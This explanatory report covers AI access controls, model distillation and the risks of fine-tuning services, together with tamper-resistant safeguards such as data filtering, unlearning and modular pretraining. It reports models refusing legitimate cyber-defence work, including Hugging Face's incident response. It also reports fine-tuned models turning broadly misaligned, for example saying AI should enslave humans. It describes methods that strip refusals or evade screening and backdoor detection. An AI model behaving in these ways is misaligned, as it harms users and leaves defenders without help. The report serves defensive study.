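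*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning would have deliberately limited abilities and be open to almost everyone. Systems for research and development would require registration and identity checks, with stricter requirements for more capable systems. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, and every use would be recorded.

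Four criteria determine the tier: how capable the system is, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and what it is for and how safely it has behaved. The system goes into the highest tier that any of them indicates, so a developer could not get a powerful hacking agent into the lowest tier by calling it a teaching aid. Under the proposal, an independent body would define the tiers, because developers lack outside checks and laws tend to be slow and imprecise.

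These tiers are less flexible than OpenAI's split release. Astra would probably belong in the top tier, so a small business would need to be vetted before using it even to write a spreadsheet formula. OpenAI lets that business use Astra and blocks only the dangerous requests. The stricter approach would be better if the safeguards were easy to defeat, because far fewer people could try. The matrix could support either policy.

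### How people get in without permission

Unauthorised people reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had chosen its users carefully. If 50 approved organisations each let 100 employees and contractors use the model, 5,000 people have accounts that someone could steal, share or abuse. Anthropic can cut off unauthorised access when it finds it, but the intruder will still know about any flaws the model has already found for them.

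Fake accounts are harder to deal with because anyone can open an ordinary account. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to distil Claude.

To distil a model, the copier sends it a large set of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If the answers show how to find errors in programs, the new model gets better at finding them. The original's filters and account rules are not in the answers, so the copy does not inherit them. Refusals do appear among the answers, but the copier can delete them before training or avoid the questions that lead to them. The copy usually learns only part of what the original can do, because what it learns depends on which questions the copier asks.

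Verifying users before giving them access to hacking tools does little to prevent copying, because the copier can ask for ordinary programming help, which requires no special access, and skill at programming carries over to hacking. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for cybersecurity, The Standard reports, but the model found flaws that had gone unnoticed for years or even decades.

Spreading the copying across thousands of accounts also makes it harder to notice. A copier that wants a million answers and has 24,000 accounts needs only about 42 from each, which is no more than an ordinary user might ask for in a week. The developer has to find features that the accounts share, such as similar questions or payment details. The developer could instead check every customer's identity, but then millions of people would have to show identity documents to get help with an email. A determined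 company could also still pay real people to open accounts.

Anthropic's claim warrants caution because the company competes with those it accused, and outsiders cannot easily check how it linked the accounts to them. The number of accounts is also weak evidence of how much the companies' models improved, since a developer might also use a rival's model for testing or everyday programming. American security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies in September, which makes large-scale copying more plausible but does not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it.

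### What trusted access costs defenders

The clearest drawback is the loss of privacy. Individuals have to prove their identity to OpenAI and let it monitor their work. Their requests may also describe unrepaired weaknesses in their own systems or a client's. If thousands of defenders use the same service, its records become very valuable to a thief. Customers can opt out of having their Daybreak use included in training data, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, but this does not remove the records needed for monitoring.

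Small defenders get less access, since a researcher who works alone can apply for Blue but not for Red, however good their record of finding flaws. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports complaints from security researchers that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. OpenAI's own figures support the complaints, at least for advanced work, where Blue raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised access to critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, but the subsidy does not guarantee approval.

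Access also depends on where defenders live. Daybreak is not available in every region. Until June 2026, only selected organisations in the United States and Britain could use Mythos Preview, according to NDTV Profit's *India Gets Access To Mythos AI Model As Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing*. The expansion reportedly reached countries including India, Japan, South Korea and several in Europe, but still left out most of the world. Defenders in the remaining countries face attackers who can download a capable model wherever they are.

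Even a well-known American company can lack access to the models it needs during an attack. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model repository. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Approval that comes after an attack has begun may be too late, so trusted access works best for organisations that apply in advance.

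Trusted access also gives developers power over who can defend themselves well. Selling security tools is an important source of revenue for OpenAI, according to Forlini, which gives the company a reason to favour large customers. Kembery and Reed point to the opposite danger, that a developer may admit too many people because each one pays. A security firm with access to GPT-6 Cyber may also have an advantage over a competitor that OpenAI has turned down.

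People whom OpenAI rejects have little recourse. The company lets users appeal bans, but its support staff cannot override a failed Daybreak verification or explain the checks behind it. In one case OpenAI removed some users' access because of its own technical error, apologised, and told them to apply again without guaranteeing that they would get back in. OpenAI could give the few thousand people involved written reasons and a human review at little cost. Decisions about which companies or countries get the strongest models are harder to leave to a developer. An independent body could make them, or a government could approve the customers itself.

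## Fine-tuning sold as a service

Identity checks and filters control how people use a model as its developer trained it, but a fine-tuning service lets customers change the model. An insurance company, for example, might upload 500 of its best replies to policyholders so that the model learns to write in the same style. The tuned model may refuse fewer harmful requests than the original, even if none of the replies is harmful.

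### Why ordinary training can weaken refusals

A model acquires most of its abilities in its main training run, from an enormous amount of text and code. The developer then trains it to refuse certain requests, using far less data. A model that refuses to write a phishing email therefore usually still has the skill to write one. In a January 2024 policy brief, Stanford HAI, a research institute, concluded that fine-tuning on harmful examples mostly removes a model's guardrails and exposes the underlying abilities. The fine-tuned models also complied with kinds of harmful requests that the researchers had never trained them on.

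A customer's training changes the same weights that produce the model's refusals. Each example adjusts those weights so that the model is more likely to give similar answers. The insurer's 500 replies all help the person who wrote in, so they train the model to help and include no examples of refusing.

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which a small share of harmful data in fine-tuning made models stop refusing harmful requests, and experiments on OpenAI's service in which harmless data alone weakened refusals. A developer therefore can't prevent this just by turning away customers with bad intentions.

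### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, a user asked for ordinary code and received code with a security flaw and no warning. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

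The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used another model to score the answers for harm and left out incoherent ones. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, 20% of the time, up from none before the training. One answer said that AI should enslave humans, and another suggested that a user fed up with their husband consider hiring a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

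The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker ones, so more capable models may be more vulnerable. Other teams produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and Betley and colleagues caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

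Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The researchers suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers, which is malicious when the flaws are hidden from the user but not when the user requested them.

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, while models trained to stop refusing complied with such requests but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. A provider that checks only whether a tuned model refuses harmful requests could therefore approve one that gives dangerous advice to people with innocent questions.

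According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), several teams later traced part of the cause to a single pattern in a model's internal activity, which one team called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern makes the model misbehave, and weakening it suppresses the misbehaviour. If insecure code and cruel advice both draw on this pattern, training a model to write insecure code will also make it more likely to give cruel advice. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressing such patterns substantially reduced misalignment. A provider could do this during a customer's fine-tuning because it controls the weights.

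A simpler remedy is to mix harmless examples into the data. In one study that Betley and colleagues review, insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples before the model became misaligned. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that mixing can hide the problem without removing it. They combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the tuned models eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as code. The instruction made the questions resemble the training data.

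| Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions, with up to 90% insecure code | Code-style questions, with 20% insecure code | Code-style questions, with 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Models still showed some misalignment on code-style questions when only 5% of their training data was insecure code. Some also remained after a second round of training on 10,000 harmless conversations. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one bored on a road trip.

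Dubiński and colleagues also revisited training on insecure code meant for teaching, which had seemed safe in the original study. GPT-4.1 misbehaved after this training too when the questions resembled the training examples. The remedies still help by reducing the rate of misbehaviour, but good behaviour on standard questions is weak evidence that a tuned model is safe.

### Who can still fine-tune a model

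A provider can limit the risk by choosing its customers. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning, so it has stopped admitting new ones. According to the company, organisations that had never used the service have been barred from it since 7 May 2026. On 2 July, existing customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the right to train new versions. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027.

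Fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, so a company that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January will be able to use its version for less than two weeks. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice, so the closure is not evidence that the company considers fine-tuning too dangerous.

Limiting the service to active customers keeps out someone who opens an account just to train a harmful model. It doesn't stop an existing customer who turns to crime, or an honest one whose training data accidentally weakens the model's refusals.

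Microsoft was still promoting fine-tuning on its Foundry platform in April 2026. Its *Beyond the Prompt* recommends fine-tuning to companies that want consistent answers that follow their policies. Anthropic, Google and Mistral have also offered fine-tuning, though the terms may have changed since researchers listed these services in 2025.

Other firms fine-tune open-weight models for their customers. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines. Tinker manages the processors and saves the tuned versions, so customers can train even very large models, including one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with simple commands. Such a firm could vet its customers as strictly as a closed developer does, but this would prevent less harm, because a customer it turned away could download the same model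 and rent processors elsewhere. Vetting would mainly stop people who can't run the training themselves. Outsiders can't easily tell how carefully these firms vet their customers.

### Screening the data

According to *Antibody* (2026), research on this problem usually assumes that the provider fully controls the training, while the customer supplies the data and may include harmful examples on purpose or by accident. The obvious precaution is to check the data before training.

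Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check of training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the data contains too much of any of these, training fails and the customer receives a list of the categories. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have adjusted the filters on their other Microsoft models.

This check should catch a customer who uploads openly violent material, and it can warn an honest customer about a few bad examples in a large file. But none of the four categories covers malicious code or political deception, so a file of insecure programs would probably pass, as would 5,000 polite posts attributed to invented voters.

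Adding categories would help only with data that looks harmful. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) report in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that researchers have shown training data can defeat content screening even when every example looks harmless. Betley and colleagues add that the data needn't cover every kind of harmful behaviour it causes, so a provider may not know what to look for.

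Screening also blocks legitimate customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe for fine-tuning its newer models, although it had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5 and its moderation tool had flagged nothing. This is one person's account, but it shows why customers need an explanation they can act on. Providers have a reason to keep explanations vague, because the same details would help people evade the screening.

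### Limits on the training itself

If harmful examples get through, the provider can reduce their effect during training. *Surgery* (2026) groups together methods that keep the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* describes weighting each example by how safe it appears, so that suspicious examples change the model less. Both approaches should help an honest customer whose file contains a few bad examples. Weighting does little if every example appears safe, and a tight limit on change may prevent a customer from teaching the model something new, such as a rare language.

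*A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested how long such protection lasts by applying six defences to four open-weight models and continuing the same harmful training for three passes through the data. In most cases the protection faded as the training went on. One defence kept harmful answers low on one model, and some models became harmful only with a loss of general ability.

That result is less discouraging for a hosted service than for published weights, because a host can limit the number of passes, while someone who has the weights can always train for longer. A defence that only delays the damage may be enough if the host stops the training in time. The host would have to count all the training a model has received, because OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a version they have already tuned (*Supervised fine-tuning*). Otherwise a customer could get around a limit of three passes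 by submitting the same file four times.

The provider can also add its own safety examples. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes LISA, a method that alternates between training on the customer's examples and on examples of safe behaviour. The insurer's model would keep training on refusals while it learned the insurer's style. This directly addresses the forgetting, and the provider doesn't have to judge the customer's intentions.

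The results on conditional misalignment are a reason for caution, because a model can learn to behave well in general but badly in situations that resemble the customer's data. However, Dubiński and colleagues added general helpful conversations rather than the refusals a provider would probably use, so their results don't show how well safety examples would protect refusals.

### Testing the tuned model

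After training, the provider can test the new version before the customer can use it. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including propaganda, violence and advice on illegal acts, according to the safety section of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks it if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate.

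Such tests can catch the insurer's problem, where refusals have weakened generally, though neither side intended it. They are much worse at finding a model that misbehaves only in certain situations, because a standard list of questions may never create those situations.

Egler and colleagues tried to solve this with an auditing agent, an AI system that investigates each tuned model individually. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, query the original and tuned models side by side, write programs and run a set of 330 harmful requests, which it could adapt to what it had seen in the data. It then gave the tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. Comparing the two models separates what the customer's training changed from faults that were already there.

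The researchers audited eight harmful models and five harmless ones 20 times each. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Running the standard 330 requests alone detected 19.4%.

The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it appears because the five harmless models account for only 100 audits, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one mistaken audit. When no false alarms were allowed, the same set-up detected only 6.2% of the harmful models, though one with fewer tools detected 45.3%. Some of the false alarms may also have been correct in a sense, since training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and the agent sometimes noticed this.

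Even an auditor of this quality would be useful, because providers have far fewer models to check than requests. Suppose a provider trains 10,000 models a month, of which 20 are malicious. The auditor would catch about 11 of the malicious models and wrongly flag about 100 others. A small team could examine all the flagged models, about one in ten of which would be malicious. By comparison, the request filter in the earlier example wrongly blocked about 40,000 requests a day.

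Some tools examine a model's weights instead of its answers. Many fine-tuning methods leave the original model as it is and store the changes in a small extra file called an adapter. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes PEFTGuard, which checks an adapter's weights for signs that someone has trained the model to misbehave when it meets a hidden trigger. PEFTGuard had near-perfect accuracy across the tasks tested and doesn't need to guess the trigger, so it is a good complement to questioning the model. However, someone who knows how it works may be able to evade it.

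A provider can sometimes repair a model that fails instead of rejecting it. The same survey describes a method called Antidote, which finds and removes the parameters most responsible for harmful behaviour, with little loss of usefulness. This would be much better for the insurer than being told to fix 500 replies that contain nothing wrong. The provider would have to retest the repaired model.

### What the provider can do after deployment

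The tuned model still runs on the provider's servers, so filters can check its requests and answers even if tuning has removed its refusals. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most of the attempts that got past refusal training, so a customer who removes the refusals from a model behind similar classifiers may gain little when asking about weapons.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists classifiers, cybersecurity checks and monitoring for misalignment among the safeguards that OpenAI applies itself. This monitoring could reveal a problem that appears only in real use, such as bad advice to people on fishing trips, though not until some users had received the advice.

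Fine-tuning may also weaken some filters. It changes the internal activations that a probe such as Anthropic's uses, so a provider would need to check that the probe still works on each tuned version. A separate classifier that uses only the text avoids this problem but costs more to run.

The provider can also withdraw the model. Microsoft's customers cannot download models they have fine-tuned through its serverless service, so they have no copy if Microsoft cuts off access. Withdrawal does not undo what a customer has already done with the model's answers. The customer also keeps the training data and can use it to fine-tune an open-weight model.

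### Does hosted fine-tuning make restrictions on open weights pointless?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting the distribution of weights leaves "the more fundamental vulnerability untouched". The main case for such restrictions is that people can fine-tune a downloaded model until it stops refusing, but customers can do the same to a closed model whenever its developer sells fine-tuning. Stanford HAI (2024) likewise warned that closed models with a fine-tuning API are much closer in risk to open models than to models that nobody outside the developer can change. Both are right about the training, because the same examples can weaken a model's refusals whoever owns the servers.

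*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that a provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning API and revoke the resulting model, while nobody can do either once the weights are public. If a customer turns a hosted model into a tool for writing ransomware, the host can block the requests, trace the account and delete the model. A host can also stop selling fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing, whereas Meta can't stop people from fine-tuning the copies of Llama they already have.

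This reply works only for a host that keeps the tuned weights and notices the misuse. A service that lets customers download their tuned version gives up the same control as a developer that publishes weights. A host that relies on an auditor like the one Egler and colleagues built would miss nearly half of the malicious models before deployment. To catch the rest, it would depend on its filters and monitoring, which are strongest for biological and chemical weapons and weakest for disinformation. Someone who fine-tunes a hosted model to write propaganda in the voices of invented voters might use it for months before the host noticed. Gomes's argument is therefore more convincing for persuasion than for weapons.

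The risk of selling fine-tuning also depends on how capable the tuned model is. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are far behind the leading models of late 2026. An attacker who wants help with hacking would almost certainly do better to download a newer open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, so OpenAI's old fine-tuning service adds little to what attackers can already do. Selling the same service for GPT-6 Astra would add much more, because a customer who removed its refusals and got past the filters would have hacking abilities that no open-weight model is known to match.

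## Safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights

A company that sells fine-tuning can keep its filters running on a model whose refusals a customer has weakened. A developer that publishes weights cannot rely on filters, because people who download the model can leave them off. Any limit that still works without filters must be in the model itself. Either the model lacks knowledge that the harmful task requires, or it is hard to train to do the task.

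Tamper resistance is how well a safety limit survives changes to the weights. Researchers usually measure it by how much further training the limit withstands, counted in tokens or in steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult.

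Bengio and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that people can cheaply reverse most techniques for protecting open-weight models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached a similar conclusion. The main exception is a method that developers must apply before training the model.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They used another model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched all the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. A classifier screened the rest, and those it classified as hazardous were removed, so a harmless chapter on cell biology could stay in. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier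 and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8 to 9% of the total.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some of them on filtered data, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that is related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard test, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess. They also added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

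The researchers then trained these models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it can't help a developer that has already trained its model on unfiltered data.

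The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The extra text was about 0.05% of what the models had processed in training, and each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the documents and test questions they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000. That cost would put off most amateurs. A state weapons programme could afford it, but presumably already employs biologists who know the facts.

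It is also uncertain how well the result applies to the models people worry about. The researchers did not train their test models to be competitive, and Llama 3.1 405B has nearly 60 times as many parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research in which filtering reduced performance in the unwanted field more in larger models than in smaller ones. But larger models may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves this question open and cites an ineffective attempt at filtering for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

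*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even perfect filtering does not by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to learn the removed material later.

Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Biological data is well suited to filtering because databases usually record which organism a sequence comes from. Filtering ordinary text is less precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents can remove too much good data. The alternative is to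 hide only the unwanted words.

### Unlearning what a model already knows

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so a developer doesn't have to repeat the whole training run. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, describe the aim that most such methods share. In simplified notation, the developer looks for weights θ that

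*minimise H(θ) + λ · K(θ)*

H(θ) is high when the model is still likely to give the unwanted answers, and K(θ) is high when it has lost ordinary abilities. The number λ sets how much weight the developer gives to lost abilities relative to unwanted answers.

Methods differ mainly in how they reduce H. RMU, one of the best known, scrambles the model's internal activity on text about the forbidden subject and is designed to keep that activity unchanged on other text. Circuit breaking redirects the activity so that it no longer resembles what the forbidden text used to produce. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking on their unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model. Before any tampering, it suppressed knowledge on the multiple-choice test slightly better than filtering did, with similarly small effects on general abilities.

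The weakness of H(θ) is that it describes the model only at release, not how it will respond to more training. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-2B, an open-weight model with about two billion parameters, using facts about 20 invented authors that the model had never seen. They applied four unlearning methods to some of the facts, then trained the model on others about the same authors. All four methods preserved at least 95% of the model's usefulness, but none prevented it from learning. A score for how much of the answers the model could reproduce rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another method, NPO.

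### Preparing a model for later tampering

A developer can try to close this gap by simulating the tampering before release. For each simulated attack A, let A(θ) be the weights that the attack would produce. The developer then looks for weights that

*minimise the average of H(A(θ)) over many attacks + λ · K(θ)*

In each round of training, the developer copies the model, trains the copy on hazardous material as an attacker might, and measures how capable the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the next attack will achieve less, and checks that the original can still do ordinary work. This takes a lot of computation because every adjustment requires a small simulated attack. The training also prepares the model only for attacks that resemble the simulated ones.

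O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, the best-known method of this kind, out of their comparison because it was delicate and needed a lot of computation. They cite earlier evaluations in which models protected by TAR resisted further training poorly, wrote less fluently and got worse at unrelated tasks. They tested latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity rather than its weights. It took only four optimisation steps to find the disturbances for each training step. Adding it to circuit breaking made little difference overall. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly made both defences ineffective.

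Li and colleagues propose gradient-sealed unlearning, a way to anticipate tampering that takes less computation. Training changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the model's answers. Many units in a network stop responding when their input is strongly negative, so training has almost no effect through them. The researchers first train a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject and note which units become more active. They then adjust the original model so that those units' inputs fall far below zero when it processes text on that subject. This should leave fewer units through which further training on the subject can change the model.

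In a preliminary test on the two-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues blocked learning in the 10% of units in each layer that had been identified using the copy. This reduced what the model learned by about 24%, so most of the learning evidently happened elsewhere in the model. The complete method also suppresses answers directly, and they report that it resists further training better than existing unlearning methods in several model families.

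They count an attack as successful only if the model becomes good enough at the forbidden task and remains good enough at ordinary ones. They exclude attacks that ruin the model because the hazardous ability may then come mainly from the attacker's data. This is a reasonable way to judge what the released model contributed, but someone who wants help with a single weapon may not care whether the model can still do ordinary tasks.

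Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, build the resistance in earlier, while the model is still in its main training run. They first filter out a fifth of the training text. The rest trains the model in the usual way, by moving the weights in the direction that makes it better at predicting the text. After every 50 such steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on the most hazardous quarter of the text they removed. If g is the direction that would make predictions worse and η the size of a normal step, the two kinds of update are roughly:

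*ordinary text: θ becomes θ − η · g*
*unwanted text: θ becomes θ + c · η · g*

The number c sets the strength of the suppression. Very small models can't do anything dangerous, so Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous field. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The last two columns show how much worse each model did than the unfiltered one on tests outside medicine.

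| Method | Medical text needed (million tokens) | Increase in error, general tests | Increase in error, biology tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Filtering single words | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 2.09 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

Suppression multiplied the necessary text by three at 113 million parameters, and this factor grew with model size, reaching 20. Yet two million tokens is only about 15 to 20 novels' worth of text, or 0.01% of what the model had processed in training. Glarou and Jaggi stress that their results do not establish that the trend continues in larger models or in genuinely hazardous fields.

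Filtering alone failed here after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million, but the two tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model can get better at that by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style, which probably takes little text. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. The model that Glarou and Jaggi used as their standard was also small, so it was easier to match. A developer that advertises how many tokens its safeguards withstand should therefore also disclose what it tested.

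### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so someone modifying the model to get answers about a virus only has to undo the refusals, and training it on a few examples of answering may be enough. If the developer filtered information about the virus out of the training data, the person modifying the model has to find the facts and teach them to it.

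The experiment with Wikipedia articles supports this explanation, because the fine-tuning that defeated circuit breaking did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. An ordinary user, such as a hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records, might accidentally remove an added safeguard, but that training would not teach the model about weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues found that adding deliberately wrong documents about biological threats to the training data protected models no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

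Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing facts with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, which is a good reason to combine the two methods. However, no defence in the study withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

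O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for a single fact in a short abstract. It is less convincing for a model that can search the web and combine 50 technical papers into a plan, which may be exactly the help a beginner needs. Filtering therefore works best for information that is hard to find.

For hosted models, the same weakness can be useful. A developer could filter hazardous biology out of its model and give approved researchers a database of the missing papers. Other customers would get the same model without the database. This would suit trusted access, because the developer could revoke a researcher's use of the database without retraining the model.

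### Taking hacking out of a model that writes code

Filtering training data is well suited to biological weapons because developing them depends on specialised facts that relatively few documents contain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that filtering can create durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. The paper leaves open whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, as offensive hacking is with defensive security.

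To fix a program that crashes when a user types an unusually long name, a programmer has to work out what the program does with the extra characters. An attacker has to work out the same thing, and both may write a short test that triggers the fault. If developers filtered out every training document that explains such faults, the model would write less secure software and be worse at repairing it. If they kept those documents, the model would still learn most of what an attacker needs.

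Claude Mythos Preview became good at finding security flaws although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for cybersecurity. If that ability came from general skill at programming and reasoning, removing security textbooks from its training data would not have prevented it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, the closest attempt in 2026 to remove a model's knowledge of cybersecurity while keeping its general coding ability. GRAM adds a small module to the network for each sensitive field. When the training text is a paper on cybersecurity, training always adjusts the cybersecurity module but adjusts the main network only half the time. Web pages and ordinary code train the main network. The developer can delete a module before publishing the weights, and most of what the model learned about that field should disappear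 with it.

Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and code, with modules for cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module removed, the model did about as poorly in that field as a model trained on filtered data, and nearly as well as an ordinary model on everything else. Producing five versions took one training run instead of five. A further 500,000 tokens of training restored about as little of the removed abilities as it did after filtering, and much less than after unlearning. The pattern held in models of up to five billion parameters.

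GRAM did better than filtering when half of the documents had no label showing their field. On average, the GRAM model could predict text from the removed fields as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. This advantage is useful because nobody can label every document on the internet correctly, but the GRAM model still kept a good deal of ability in the removed fields.

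These results do not show that GRAM can remove hacking skill. The "cybersecurity" data in the experiment consisted of academic papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted them, not whether it could break into computer systems. Ordinary code stayed in the main network, and the ability learned from it would probably be more useful to an attacker. The success with Lisp is not very reassuring either, because Lisp looks different from other programming languages, which makes it easy to determine which module to adjust during training. A malicious Python program may look just like a legitimate one. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps substantially with a desirable one.

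The medical experiment gives a rough idea of how much a more aggressive attempt might harm a model's other abilities. Every method that made Glarou and Jaggi's model worse at medicine also made it worse at biology, the nearest field they wanted to keep, and the damage was greater there than on general tests. The nearest field to hacking is programming, one of the main uses of these models. Bengio and colleagues note that limiting abilities can conflict with a developer's commercial aims, and give coding as their example. Some Chinese developers have nevertheless cut the hacking abilities of recent models. Whether such cuts survive further training depends on how the developer made them, because a model that has only learned to refuse or fail at attacks may quickly regain its hacking abilities.

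A developer could still filter narrower material from the training data, such as the source code of known malware and detailed accounts of past break-ins. This might slow a beginner who relies on the model to know which techniques exist. But much of this information is public because defenders need it, and an AI agent can look it up during an attack. Filtering would therefore mainly remove the hacking knowledge that is easiest to get elsewhere.

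### Persuasion and ordinary writing

The ability to persuade is even harder to remove. A model that can write a charity's appeal can also write a post in the voice of an invented voter, which takes no additional specialist knowledge. In the experiments on political persuasion, the models' advantage seemed to come from producing many checkable claims quickly, which any good writing assistant can do.

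Research on offensive text suggests that filtering training data would do little to prevent propaganda. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers filtered out toxic and other harmful content and then trained the models to behave safely. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Writing propaganda seems closer to a tendency. Even if a developer removed every known propaganda leaflet, a model trained on newspaper columns, advertisements and court speeches would still learn to argue.

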